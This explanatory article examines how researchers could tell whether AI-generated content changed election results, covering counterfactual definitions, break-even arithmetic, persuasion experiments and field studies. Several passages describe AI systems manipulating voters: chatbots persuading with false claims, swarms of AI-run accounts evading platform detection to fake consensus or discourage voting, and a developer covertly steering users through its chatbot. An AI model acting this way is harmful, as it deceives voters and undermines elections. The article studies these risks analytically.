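# What evidence could show whether AI-generated content changed election outcomes

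## What it means for AI-generated content to change an election result

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video on request, and can hold a conversation. Since 2023, campaigns and their supporters have used them to make advertisements, write leaflets and imitate politicians. The term "AI-generated content" covers all of this material, whether or not it deceives anyone, including chatbots' answers to voters' questions about the election. The narrower term "deepfake" means an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not.

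Spending on AI-generated political ads has grown fast, at least in the United States. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put that sum at more than 3,000 times the spending of the 2024 cycle and attributed 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. These figures don't show whether such content has ever changed who won an election, which is much harder to determine.

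AI-generated content changed an election result if the result would have been different without it, with the candidates, the economy and the rest of the campaign unchanged. The result the election would have had without the content is called the counterfactual result.

People often substitute weaker claims for the claim that AI-generated content changed an election result: that the content existed, that people saw it, that they believed it, or that it moved some votes. Each can be true while the result stays the same. In October 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Leal, 2026) counted more than 200 AI-made commercials and rightly described their electoral impact as yet to be seen. Belief is also poor evidence of an effect on votes. A voter can believe a fake and still vote as planned, or see that a cartoonish AI attack ad isn't real and still think a little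 less of its target.

Hungary's 2026 election shows that AI-generated content can spread widely without winning the election for the side that uses it. According to *Hungary's 2026 election*, an analysis by the European Digital Media Observatory, pro-government media circulated an AI-written "program" of the rival party Tisza, with invented promises such as extra taxes on pets. A tabloid about these promises went to every household despite a court ruling. Fidesz, which had used AI extensively, still did not win. It might have done worse without the AI-generated content, in which case the content changed votes but not the result.

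Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported on midterms in which James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. His win shows that the deepfakes did not defeat him, but it can't show that they swayed nobody, because he might have won by more without them.

AI-generated content can have changed an election result only if, on balance, it helped the winner. If most AI-made ads in a given year come from one party, the races to examine are those that party narrowly won and any where its ads backfired.

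The word "without" is still ambiguous, because a campaign that gave up its AI-made ad might run nothing or might pay people to make a similar one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, made both comparisons in one experiment on immigration policy. Compared with an unrelated video, a chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and a video of a human advocate moved it by 0.349. The researchers could not distinguish the two effects. A chatbot campaign with effects like these could change a close result even though AI added nothing that a human advocate could not have supplied. The claim that AI-generated content changed a result concerns the first comparison, in which the content is simply removed, while claims that AI gives campaigns a new power require a comparison with human-made content.

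### Winners, run-off places, seats and coalitions

"Result" usually means the winner, but elections also decide other things, such as who reaches a run-off. In the first round of Peru's 2026 presidential election, Keiko Fujimori came first with 2,877,678 votes and Roberto Sánchez second with 2,015,114, according to Andina's *Peru's 2026 Elections* (2026), which put them both in the run-off. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) reports that Rafael López-Aliaga finished third, only 21,209 votes behind Sánchez. Had López-Aliaga finished second, he would have faced Fujimori instead, and nobody knows who would have won.

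In a legislative election, changing the result can mean changing who wins a seat or which party holds the majority. In Minnesota's 1st Congressional District, the Democrat Jake Johnson led by 317 votes after a hand recount, with certification due on December 8. A few hundred votes could have changed who represents southern Minnesota, but MPR News' *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat* (2026) notes that the win does not change the balance of power in Washington. Taking away the Democrats' majority in the 435-seat House would have required reversing 43 of their 260 wins, so the relevant margin for control is roughly the one in the 43rd-closest seat they won.

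When no party wins a majority, the result may be a coalition. Fujimori's party won the most seats in both chambers of Peru's Congress but needs agreements with other parties to pass laws, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Perú 2026 Informe Final* (2026). A shift of a few seats among the smaller parties could change which agreements are possible without changing which party is largest. Anyone who claims that AI-generated content changed an outcome therefore has to specify which outcome, because each has its own margin.

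### The causal chain

For the content to change a result, five things have to happen:

1. Someone makes the content.
2. It reaches voters.
3. It changes whom some of them choose, or whether they vote.
4. The change lasts until they cast their ballots.
5. The net change, after gains and losses cancel, exceeds the margin.

Chen and colleagues build their study around two of these steps, which they take from earlier political science. A voter must "receive" a message before they can "accept" it. Chen and colleagues point out that most laboratory research on AI persuasion deals only with acceptance, since the researchers supply the exposure themselves. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay arguing that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes, describes obstacles at both steps: target audiences are hard to reach, and mass persuasion is hard even when the message arrives.

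To change a result, an effect must also last until polling day. When Chen and colleagues questioned participants again after five weeks, the chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.363 scale points to 0.206, or 57 percent of its original size. They measured a policy opinion, and effects on votes may fade differently. But if they faded at the same rate, a message seen five weeks before an election would have to change how almost 9 percent of its audience intended to vote for 5 percent to still be changed on election day.

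### The break-even effect

The effect needed to change the result depends on the winner's margin and the share of voters the content reached. In a two-candidate race with V votes cast, a winner whose margin is a share m of the votes leads by mV votes. Suppose the content reached a share r of the voters, and a net share e of those reached voted for the winner instead of the loser because of it.

A switched vote moves the margin by two, since one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Take the content away and the winner's lead shrinks from mV to mV − 2erV. It reaches zero when

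e = m / (2r)

This is the break-even effect for switching. If the content persuades a voter to stay home, the margin changes by only one vote, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains none. The break-even effect for abstention is therefore m / r, which is twice as large.

With a margin of 1 percentage point and a reach of 10 percent, the break-even effect is 5 percentage points for switching and 10 for abstention. In a race with a million votes, the winner leads by 10,000 and the content reaches 100,000 people. If the content made 5,000 of them switch to the winner, or kept home 10,000 who would have voted for the loser, the race would have been tied without it. If it affected one more vote in either way, the other candidate would have won without it.

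The abstention figure is net, meaning the votes the loser misses minus those the winner misses, so reaching it can take many more abstentions than the figure suggests. Suppose the people a message reaches lean 60 to 40 toward the eventual loser, and it keeps the same proportion of each camp at home. For every ten people who abstain, the loser is down six votes and the winner four, so the margin moves by two. To reach the net 10 points, the message would have to keep half of everyone it reached from voting. Suppressing turnout can decide an election efficiently only if almost all the people kept home support the same candidate.

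Peru's run-off on June 7, 2026 illustrates the arithmetic with real figures, though it is not a suspected case of AI influence. Andina's *Peru's ONPE at 100%* (2026) gives the complete official count as 9,223,396 votes for Fujimori and 9,173,755 for Sánchez, a difference of 49,641 votes, or 0.27 percentage points. Andina's *Peru 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that Peru's electoral board proclaimed Fujimori the winner on July 3. If 24,821 of Fujimori's voters had chosen Sánchez instead, Sánchez would have won by a single vote. For content that reached 10 percent of those who cast a valid vote, the break-even effect is 1.35 percentage points for switching and 2.7 for abstention. Voting is compulsory in Peru, so a discouraged voter might well spoil the ballot, as more than a million people did in this run-off, but that changes the margin by the same amount as staying home.

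The next table gives the break-even effect for switching, in percentage points, at three levels of reach. The break-even effect for abstention is twice as large at each level.

| Contest | Margin (points) | Reach 1% | Reach 10% | Reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative race | 1.00 | 50 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Peru, run-off | 0.27 | 13.5 | 1.35 | 0.27 |
| Peru, second place in first round | 0.13 | 6.3 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
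| Minnesota's 1st District, after recount | 0.10 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The first-round row assumes that votes moved between López-Aliaga and Sánchez, who were competing for second place. But there were 35 tickets on the ballot. If Sánchez drew votes from the others instead, each vote would have changed the gap by one rather than two, which doubles the break-even effect.

Reach matters as much as persuasiveness in this formula, and analysts usually know less about it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites one of the few usable figures, from a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If the share among actual voters was the same, chatbots would have had to switch a net 6.25 percent of their users from the winner to the loser to erase a 1-point margin. Estimates of both reach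 and effect contain errors, so for a close race analysts can usually give only a probability that the content reversed the result.

When the margin is tiny, many other factors could also have changed the result. The EU observers in Peru found that most private media were strongly biased against Sánchez, and that third-party advertising included pro-Fujimori content and attacks on Sánchez. Sánchez's place in the run-off was also not confirmed until three weeks before the vote. If any one of these factors switched a net 24,821 votes from Sánchez to Fujimori, it changed the result in the sense defined above, and several may have done so at once. Saying that AI-generated content changed the result therefore doesn't mean that nothing else did, and the claim is less remarkable in a race this close than it sounds.

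### Why nobody can observe the change directly

Because ballots are secret, researchers can't directly check how people who saw AI-generated content voted. In the United States, the voter file, a list of registered voters, records whether each person voted but not for whom. Researchers can measure each person's turnout from these official records, but for vote choice they have to rely on what people tell them or on totals for whole areas.

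To know whether a deepfake changed someone's vote, researchers would need to know how that person would have voted without it, which they can't observe. Even if every ballot were published, the ballots would show only how people did vote. A voter who watched a deepfake on Monday and voted for the candidate it favored on Tuesday might have chosen that candidate anyway. Asking voters doesn't help much, because people are poor judges of what influenced them. A change in the polls after a video spreads doesn't help much either, because other events that week could have caused it.

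Researchers can estimate what a group would have done without the content by looking at people who did not get it. The estimate is reliable only if those people are comparable to the group.

### What experiments estimate

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 participants either to talk to a chatbot or to watch an unrelated video. Any differences between the groups before the experiment, whether in age, party or traits that nobody measured, were due to chance. The video group's views therefore estimate what the chatbot group would have thought without the chatbot. Dropout can bias this comparison if it differs between groups, which is worth checking in any study with a later follow-up. In this study, 3,412 people answered the questions five weeks later.

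Chance still causes some error in an estimate, and the standard error measures its typical size. The chatbot's estimated immediate effect was 0.363 scale points, with a standard error of 0.027. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.31 to 0.42. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval this way each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect.

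In the same experiment, some chatbots introduced themselves as human and others as AI. The estimated difference in their immediate effect was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.033, which gives an interval from about −0.06 to 0.06. This null finding is therefore consistent with a small difference in either direction.

In a real campaign, many people never open the message meant for them. Suppose researchers run a field experiment, which takes place in ordinary life, with 20,000 voters. They send a video to a random half, and one in five of that half watches it. Afterwards, 50.4 percent of the people assigned to the video support the candidate, compared with 50.0 percent of the rest. This 0.4-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of assigning people to get the video, whether or not they watched it.

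Researchers can estimate the video's effect on the people who watched it by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share who watched. Here, 0.4 points divided by 0.2 gives an effect of 2 points. This estimate is valid if nobody in the other half saw the video and if being sent it had no effect on people who didn't open it. Comparing people who watched with people who didn't would be a mistake, because those who watch a political video are probably more interested in politics and perhaps already fond of the candidate.

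The break-even effect should be compared with the effect among people who received the content if r counts only those people, and with the intention-to-treat effect if r counts everyone the campaign targeted. Suppose a campaign sends a video to half of all voters and a fifth of them watch it, so it reaches 10 percent of voters. With a 1-point margin, the break-even effect is 5 points among those who watched, or 1 point among everyone targeted. Comparing the effect measured in one group with the break-even effect for the other would make the content look five times too strong or too weak.

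The intention-to-treat effect in the imaginary experiment has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so its 95 percent interval runs from −1.0 to 1.8 points. Among exposed voters, the interval is −4.9 to 8.9 points, which includes both no effect and the 5 points that would have decided the race. With 20,000 voters, the experiment has too little statistical power to tell those two apart.

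## The main answers and where they part

Because the evidence is so imprecise, people who read the same studies reach different conclusions. Some hold that AI-generated content did not decide the 2024 elections and that earlier fears were overblown. Others warn that AI could decide a close election without anyone noticing. A more modest answer is that researchers usually cannot show or rule out that AI changed an outcome, so they should measure smaller effects instead.

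### The case that the fears were overblown

Before the 2024 elections, some commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In September 2024, before the US election, Simon, McBride and Altay disputed such predictions in *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*. Simon and Altay made the full case the next year in *Don't Panic Yet*, limiting it to broadly democratic countries.

Simon and Altay start from the difficulty of mass persuasion. People judge new information in light of their party loyalties, which often form early in life. New information does change their views, but usually only a little and seldom for long. Campaigns, parties and outside groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, yet studies of advertising and canvassing have mostly found small effects on votes or none. If professionals with that much money can barely sway voters, a cheaper way of writing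 messages shouldn't change much. Simon and Altay also suggest that so many people expect a larger effect because most of us think other people are easier to fool than we are.

Simon and Altay accept that persuasion can work. People quickly believed that Queen Elizabeth II had died because they trusted the journalists who reported it, and people also respond to strong arguments. But in a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 27 percent of people trusted generative AI for political news and information.

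Some researchers worry about voters who grow attached to a chatbot and come to trust it like a friend. Simon and Altay respond that there is little evidence of people persuading their spouses or other long-term partners to change their political views, so they doubt a chatbot would do better. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves most couples with little to argue about. Chatbot users aren't selected for agreement in this way, so there may be more room to change their views.

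Reaching an audience is also hard. Voters already receive more campaign messages than they can take in, and any new message also competes with entertainment. Most people rely on a few news sources they trust. A small group consumes a lot of misinformation, but they seek it out and had plenty before generative AI. Simon and Altay think realism doesn't help much either, because the source matters more. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a flawless one from a stranger, since people trust the BBC to have checked it. Simon and Altay accept that AI-generated content could matter more where little other information circulates. That exception may well cover local races and primaries.

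Simon and Altay also address microtargeting, which means fitting a message to what a campaign knows about the person receiving it. Generative AI removes the cost of writing a separate message for every voter, and many people feared the result. Simon and Altay reply that tailoring a message to more than a few traits brings diminishing returns, and that in experiments GPT-4's tailored messages did not persuade measurably more than its generic ones. A campaign would also need accurate, current data on each voter and would still have to pay to deliver every message.

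Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found after the 2024 election that most campaign teams had used AI only for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails. This evidence dates quickly because it describes campaigns' choices in one year, and political spending on AI-generated ads has risen steeply since then.

Finally, Simon and Altay argue that party loyalty, social identity and economic circumstances influence votes more than AI does, and that politicians who lie damage elections more than fake videos do. This is very likely true, but a much weaker influence can still decide a very close race.

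They also argue that if AI-generated content had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left clearer traces, such as unusual gaps between polls and results or odd patterns in voter engagement. Nobody saw such traces, so they conclude that the evidence rules out "strong, measurable effects" but leaves subtler ones open. This is a good argument against a swing of many points, but polls often miss by more than the margin in Peru's run-off for ordinary reasons.

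### Production was never the bottleneck

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, come to a similar conclusion by asking what AI makes cheaper. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimated that each deceptive item in a database of AI use in the 2024 elections would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The robocall that imitated President Joe Biden before the New Hampshire primary used a fixed recording, which a voice impersonator could have made. Someone made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory just by cutting the word "not" out of a real video.

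If fakes were always cheap to make, the cost of making them can't be what limited misinformation. Fakes also have to reach voters, and generative AI doesn't lower the cost of distributing them. Kapoor and Narayanan add that misinformation works mainly on people who already agree with its message. These people are less sceptical of it and may pass it on even when they know it is false, while opponents are very hard to convince however good the fake is. Additional fakes therefore compete for the attention of the same partisans, few of whom were going to vote for the other side anyway.

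Kapoor and Narayanan think this analysis fits best in polarized, close races where the main parties are equally able to reach voters. Those are also the races where a small effect could change the winner. Their argument also doesn't rule out an effect on turnout. A message that excites committed partisans may not change whom they prefer, but could change how many of them vote.

The cost comparison addresses what AI adds beyond what people could fake without it, not whether the fakes changed a result. It is more useful as evidence about policy, since it suggests that restricting AI tools would not have stopped the Biden robocall.

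The argument also doesn't extend from recordings to conversations. A few hundred dollars can pay for a fake video, but not for people to talk separately with 100,000 voters, which would take 25,000 hours at 15 minutes each. Chatbots can hold these conversations without the staff, so the argument has had to change since 2024.

### What the sceptics now concede

In July 2025, Simon and Altay wrote that chatbots were persuasive but not necessarily more so than the best existing messages. Fourteen months later, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon accepts that chatbots beat seasoned campaigners at getting people to give money in an experiment. Simon now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, changing a view they already hold is harder still, and Simon expects both to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future.

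Another objection to the experiments is that researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, as Simon points out in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. It is unclear whether people would engage in the same way unpaid. Simon worries more that people could lose faith in election results if they come to believe that politicians are using AI to meddle, even where little or no meddling took place.

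The 2026 article also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign spending a million dollars would then persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000, which is a real but not revolutionary improvement.

But a saving of that size can matter in a close election. At those prices, switching enough votes to reverse Peru's run-off would cost between $1.2 million and $1.9 million. This sum is only an illustration, because Chen and colleagues were not estimating prices in Peru, persuaded voters may not stay persuaded, and a campaign might run out of people willing to talk to a chatbot long before it had switched enough votes. Simon and Altay quote an earlier version of the research, in which Chen and colleagues judged traditional persuasion much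 easier to scale up.

### The case that a decisive effect is possible

The strongest evidence of AI's persuasiveness comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and at Oxford and other universities. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) treat elections as contests in which a campaign only needs to shift opinion more than its rival does. In a close race, a modest advantage can be enough to win.

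In one set of experiments, chatbots changed people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The researchers attribute this mostly to volume, since a chatbot can fit far more factual claims into a conversation than a person has time to type. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart. If that holds in campaigns, a candidate with a more persuasive chatbot could defeat an opponent whose case is stronger.

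Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns, companies and states might get the best systems first and use them in place of human persuaders. Or every campaign might have equal access, and the advantage could then pass to the companies that build the systems. If two campaigns use equally good chatbots on equal numbers of voters, their effects should roughly cancel, but a developer could still favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

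An AI company that tried to sway voters through its own chatbot would avoid much of the difficulty of reaching them, because people open chatbots of their own accord. Hundreds of millions do so every week, and some of them ask about politics. Simon and Altay say they can't rule out this kind of manipulation, but they expect all but the subtlest attempts to come to light and provoke a backlash. A subtle attempt might still be enough to change the result of a race decided by a fraction of a percentage point.

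Hackenburg and colleagues don't predict that AI will decide elections. They think cheap persuasion might equally help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. They also list obstacles in line with Simon's view: AI can't reach everyone, people have limited attention, and few would spend 14 minutes in a text conversation about policy unless someone paid them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes the June version of their paper, in which the remaining question was "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability. The two sides have moved closer together, and both accept that a chatbot can out-argue a skilled person in text when somebody sits down to talk with it. They differ mainly over how often voters will do that.

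### How an effect could go unseen

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of covert influence in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, work toward a shared goal and adapt to how people respond, with little human supervision. Platforms usually catch coordinated fake accounts because the accounts behave too much alike. A swarm could avoid these similarities by varying its accounts' wording, posting times and personalities.

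Schroeder and colleagues think the main danger of such accounts is false consensus. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think, so a swarm could influence them without winning arguments, by making a fringe opinion look common in many communities at once. It could also test thousands of variations on a message and keep whatever worked, including messages meant to discourage particular groups from voting.

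A swarm might also harass a politician until the person withdrew from public life. That would change which candidates voters could choose from without persuading any voters. The break-even formula would not account for this effect because it assumes a fixed set of candidates.

Past influence operations give this account little support. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite the fake accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues partly attribute this to the cost and slow pace of human labor, which AI could remove. Another possible explanation, based on the sceptics' argument, is that such content mostly reaches people who are already looking for it. If so, more fluent fake accounts would reach much the same small audience. Nobody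 has yet observed a swarm changing votes, and Schroeder and colleagues call their scenarios conditional and the eventual impact "not predetermined".

Researchers can miss an effect for two reasons. They may never find the content, because it sits in private messages and chatbot conversations or comes from accounts that pass as human. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a note that their database may be missing many entries, although other trackers had similar counts. Researchers may also be unable to measure the effect of content they have found, even an ad that millions of people watched, because the effect is too small to distinguish from chance. Access to platform data would help with hidden content but would help much less with measuring such small effects.

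Timing makes both problems worse. Before the 2024 elections, Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* warned of last-minute attempts to deter people from voting and of invented events that are hard to debunk. If a fake appears the night before an election, its effect needs to last only until the vote, and fact-checkers and pollsters have no time to respond.

An influence operation is harder to keep secret in a big election than in a small one. To reach a tenth of the people who cast valid votes in Peru's run-off, an operation would have needed to reach about 1.8 million people, any of whom might have noticed something odd and reported it. In Minnesota's 1st District, 159 switched votes would have reversed a lead of 317. An operation that switched a net 5 percent of its audience could have done that by reaching about 3,200 voters. If AI does change an outcome unnoticed,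 it is more likely to happen in a small race, and national studies provide little evidence about small races.

### The case for measuring smaller effects

People in both camps accept parts of the more modest answer. Simon and Altay want much better data before anyone draws firm conclusions. Like Brennen and colleagues, who looked for AI in ads from the 2024 US campaign, they think the evidence is still thin in some respects. Platforms and AI companies have made better evidence harder to gather by giving independent researchers less access to their data.

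In their research agenda, Simon and Altay mostly propose smaller questions and don't ask whether AI changed who won. They want to know how common AI-generated election content is, whether personalized messages work better than generic ones, and how chatbots affect what voters understand about the candidates.

Schroeder and colleagues want governments and technology companies to fund independent measurement of AI's effects on society. They propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would standardize evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. They also want AI companies to submit their models to standard tests of persuasiveness. Both proposals could go ahead without proof that AI has swung an election.

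The margin determines whether it is right to go further and say that nobody can usually show or exclude a changed outcome. Researchers can exclude one in many elections, but not in the close ones that people argue about. Suppose the winner leads by 10 points and the content reached a tenth of the voters. The break-even effect is then 50 points, meaning the content would have had to switch a net half of everyone who saw it. Researchers can dismiss that without an experiment. In Peru's run-off, the break-even effect at the same reach was far too small for the imaginary experiment with 20,000 voters to detect.

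An estimate of how much a type of message shifts votes won't satisfy a losing candidate who wants to know whether AI-generated content changed their own election. It is still useful because it can be combined with the message's reach and the margin in any later race where the voters and the campaign are similar enough.

### Four factual disagreements

Much of the dispute comes down to four matters of fact and inference.

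1. **How far messages move votes and turnout.** Sceptics reason from research on advertising and canvassing, while those who warn of large effects reason from experiments with chatbots. The chatbot experiments record opinions, stated preferences or donations, so somebody has to show that the results carry over to ballots. How long the effects last is also in dispute. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after five to ten months, the chatbots' effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Sceptics can point to the size of the drop. The reply is that 1.9 points, if they were votes, would still exceed the break-even effect in Peru at a reach of 10 percent, and that a campaign could hold its conversations in the final week.

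2. **How many voters AI persuasion reaches.** The weaker a message is, the more voters it has to reach: one that switches a net half a percent of its audience would have to reach every voter to erase a 1-point margin. Sceptics expect AI-generated content to compete for attention that is already scarce. Their critics expect chatbots and networks of fake accounts to find audiences that ads don't. The total audience isn't enough to decide between them, because a message that reaches only committed supporters has few votes to switch.

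3. **How small an effect studies can detect.** Simon and Altay rule out "strong, measurable effects", but they don't give a number for "strong". An effect of 1 point is small by the standards of persuasion research and large compared with the margin in Peru. Two researchers can therefore agree about every estimate and still disagree about whether AI mattered, unless they say which effects their studies were precise enough to find.

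4. **What follows when studies find no effect.** Anyone who already thinks mass persuasion is hard will take a null finding as confirmation. Anyone who thinks the influence is covert will say that researchers looked in the wrong place. The second response can become impossible to refute, since hidden influence and no influence would look the same. The first can go wrong too, if the study would probably have missed an effect large enough to change the winner. Both sides could avoid this by stating beforehand how large an effect they expect, on which voters, and what result would change their minds.

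## How much campaign contact and advertising change vote choice

Sceptics about AI persuasion rely mostly on experiments that predate generative AI, in which real campaigns sent messages to randomly chosen voters during an election. The results are the best guide to what an AI-generated leaflet, ad or phone call could do, but they are less precise than the sceptics sometimes imply.

### Field experiments on campaign contact

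In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online ads in US elections. Their meta-analysis averaged the studies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Where they could, they used the effect among people the campaign actually reached.

Messages delivered in the last two months before a general election had an estimated average effect on vote choice of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that a contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic figure is one in 175. If the effect were 0.55 points, the top of the interval, a message would have to reach 91 percent of voters to reverse a 1-point margin. If it were 0.13 points, reaching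 every voter would not be enough.

About 70 percent of the weight in this average comes from one very precise mailing experiment, published in 2004, which found an effect of 0.01 points. Without it, the estimates average roughly 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.2. An effect of 0.4 points is still small, but a message with that effect could have reversed Peru's run-off by reaching about a third of the voters.

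There was especially little evidence on personal conversations. Eight earlier studies of personal contact close to an election had an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a group that canvasses door to door. Seven were randomized, and the other two compared how opinions changed among voters the group contacted and voters it didn't.

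In the randomized studies, researchers first recruited voters by mail for online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that few would connect the questions with a later visit. Canvassers then gave people who answered the door either a persuasive or a placebo message, chosen at random. Only those people got the follow-up survey, which kept the comparison fair.

Canvassers tailored each conversation by asking which issue mattered most to the voter and whom the voter preferred, then talking about the candidates' records on that issue. Even so, in the experiments that measured vote choice within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was about −0.25 points, with a standard error of 1. Combining all the new late-campaign studies with the older ones gives an average effect of 0.58 points for personal contact, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

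Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain the result, because the same group raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary.

### Early effects fade

Some messages persuaded voters in general elections when campaigns sent them months before election day. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that tracked these effects over time. The table gives the effect on support for the candidate in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

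| Contest and message | Early message, measured at once | Early message, measured later | Late message |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislative races, mail | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Rick Perry's campaign for governor, television | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Ohio Senate race, canvassing | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Washington state special election, canvassing | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not measured |

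Only the four early effects are statistically significant. The effect of Perry's television ads disappeared within a week.

Kalla and Broockman explain this by how much voters already know at each point in the campaign. Early on, a message can tell people something new or draw their attention to something they had ignored. By election day, they have heard from both sides and the news media and have kept whatever information they want. Most then vote based on the party label on the ballot.

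The evidence that effects fade is stronger than the evidence that late messages have no effect. The late mailings had an estimated effect of 1.6 points, with an interval from about −2.7 to 5.9, which includes the early mailings' 3-point effect. Kalla and Broockman report a statistically significant difference between the early and late effects only in Ohio.

How much a message's effect fades also seems to depend on what the message tries to change. Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot that kept 57 percent of its effect after five weeks, but the effect was on opinions about immigration policy, not on choices between candidates. The results in the table give little reason to expect changes in vote intention to last as long.

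### Where persuasion worked

Campaign contact changes more votes when the ballot has no party labels to guide voters. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.23 points in ballot-measure campaigns, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. A message with that average effect would need to reach about 15 percent of voters to reverse a 1-point margin.

The average effect in primaries was higher, at 4.51 points, and Kalla and Broockman describe the effects as clear and significant. But the interval runs from −1.40 to 10.42, so the average alone doesn't establish an effect. Individual results range from 0.4 points for robocalls to 42 points for candidate visits, and the largest estimates are extremely imprecise. The Philadelphia result, which isn't in that average, makes a real effect in some primaries more believable.

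Close to general elections, campaigns seem to persuade voters only when a candidate is unusual and the campaign works hard to find the right voters. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position, then wrote to them about the Republican incumbent's record, which many of them had misunderstood. The letters changed vote choice by 3.9 points. This method can't reach many more voters because most don't answer surveys.

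In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left flyers attacking the governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. An experiment suggested that the flyers won over Black voters but, unexpectedly, put off white voters, so the group removed many white voters from its lists. In Ohio, it also used an experiment to choose which voters to target, and its later canvassing appeared to shift the presidential vote by 2.75 points. Kalla and Broockman warn that all of these results could be due to chance, which is a reasonable worry when there are only a few positive results among dozens of null ones.

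### What tests of advertising find

Most campaign money goes on advertising, but Kalla and Broockman had few studies of television or online ads. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people, repeated weekly during the campaign. They found no large effects for particular messages, senders or audiences behind the small average. Coppock nevertheless said in a Yale University release, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), that small effects "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election".

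Campaigns' own tests support both halves of that judgment. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning organizations paid the technology company Swayable to test their ads in survey experiments. Swayable later gave researchers its whole archive, so campaigns could not choose which results the researchers saw. Across 617 ads, the average immediate effect on vote choice was 2.3 percentage points in lower-level races in 2018, 1.2 points in lower-level races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

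Some ads were much more persuasive than others. The standard deviation of their true effects, a measure of their spread around the average, was 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the three settings. Ads were therefore commonly 50 percent more or less persuasive than average. But nobody could reliably pick the persuasive ads in advance. Researchers coded each ad's tone, messenger, emotional appeal and use of facts, and these features explained very little of the difference in persuasiveness. What seemed to work in 2018 often failed in 2020.

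Neither set of experiments observed an actual vote. *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) came closer by randomizing whole areas and using official election results. Just before the 2018 midterms, Facebook and Instagram users in a randomly chosen half of 210 ZIP codes in four Florida congressional districts saw one of two videos attacking Republicans over gun control.

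The videos changed the Democratic share of the vote by an estimated −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.85, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −1.7 to 1.6 points. The campaign was small. It cost $60,000 and produced about two views per voter, many of them lasting only a few seconds. Coppock, Green and Porter combined this result with three earlier experiments on digital ads and estimated an average effect of 0.7 points, with a margin of uncertainty that just includes zero.

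Television advertising is harder to study because, as The New Republic observed, no candidate will agree to stop advertising to find out whether the ads work. Researchers mostly compare places where different numbers of ads aired. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw were the first to use one design to study elections at several levels of office. They found a small effect per person, which can add up to a meaningful one in a competitive race when a campaign runs a great many ads.

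### Removing the ads from Facebook and Instagram

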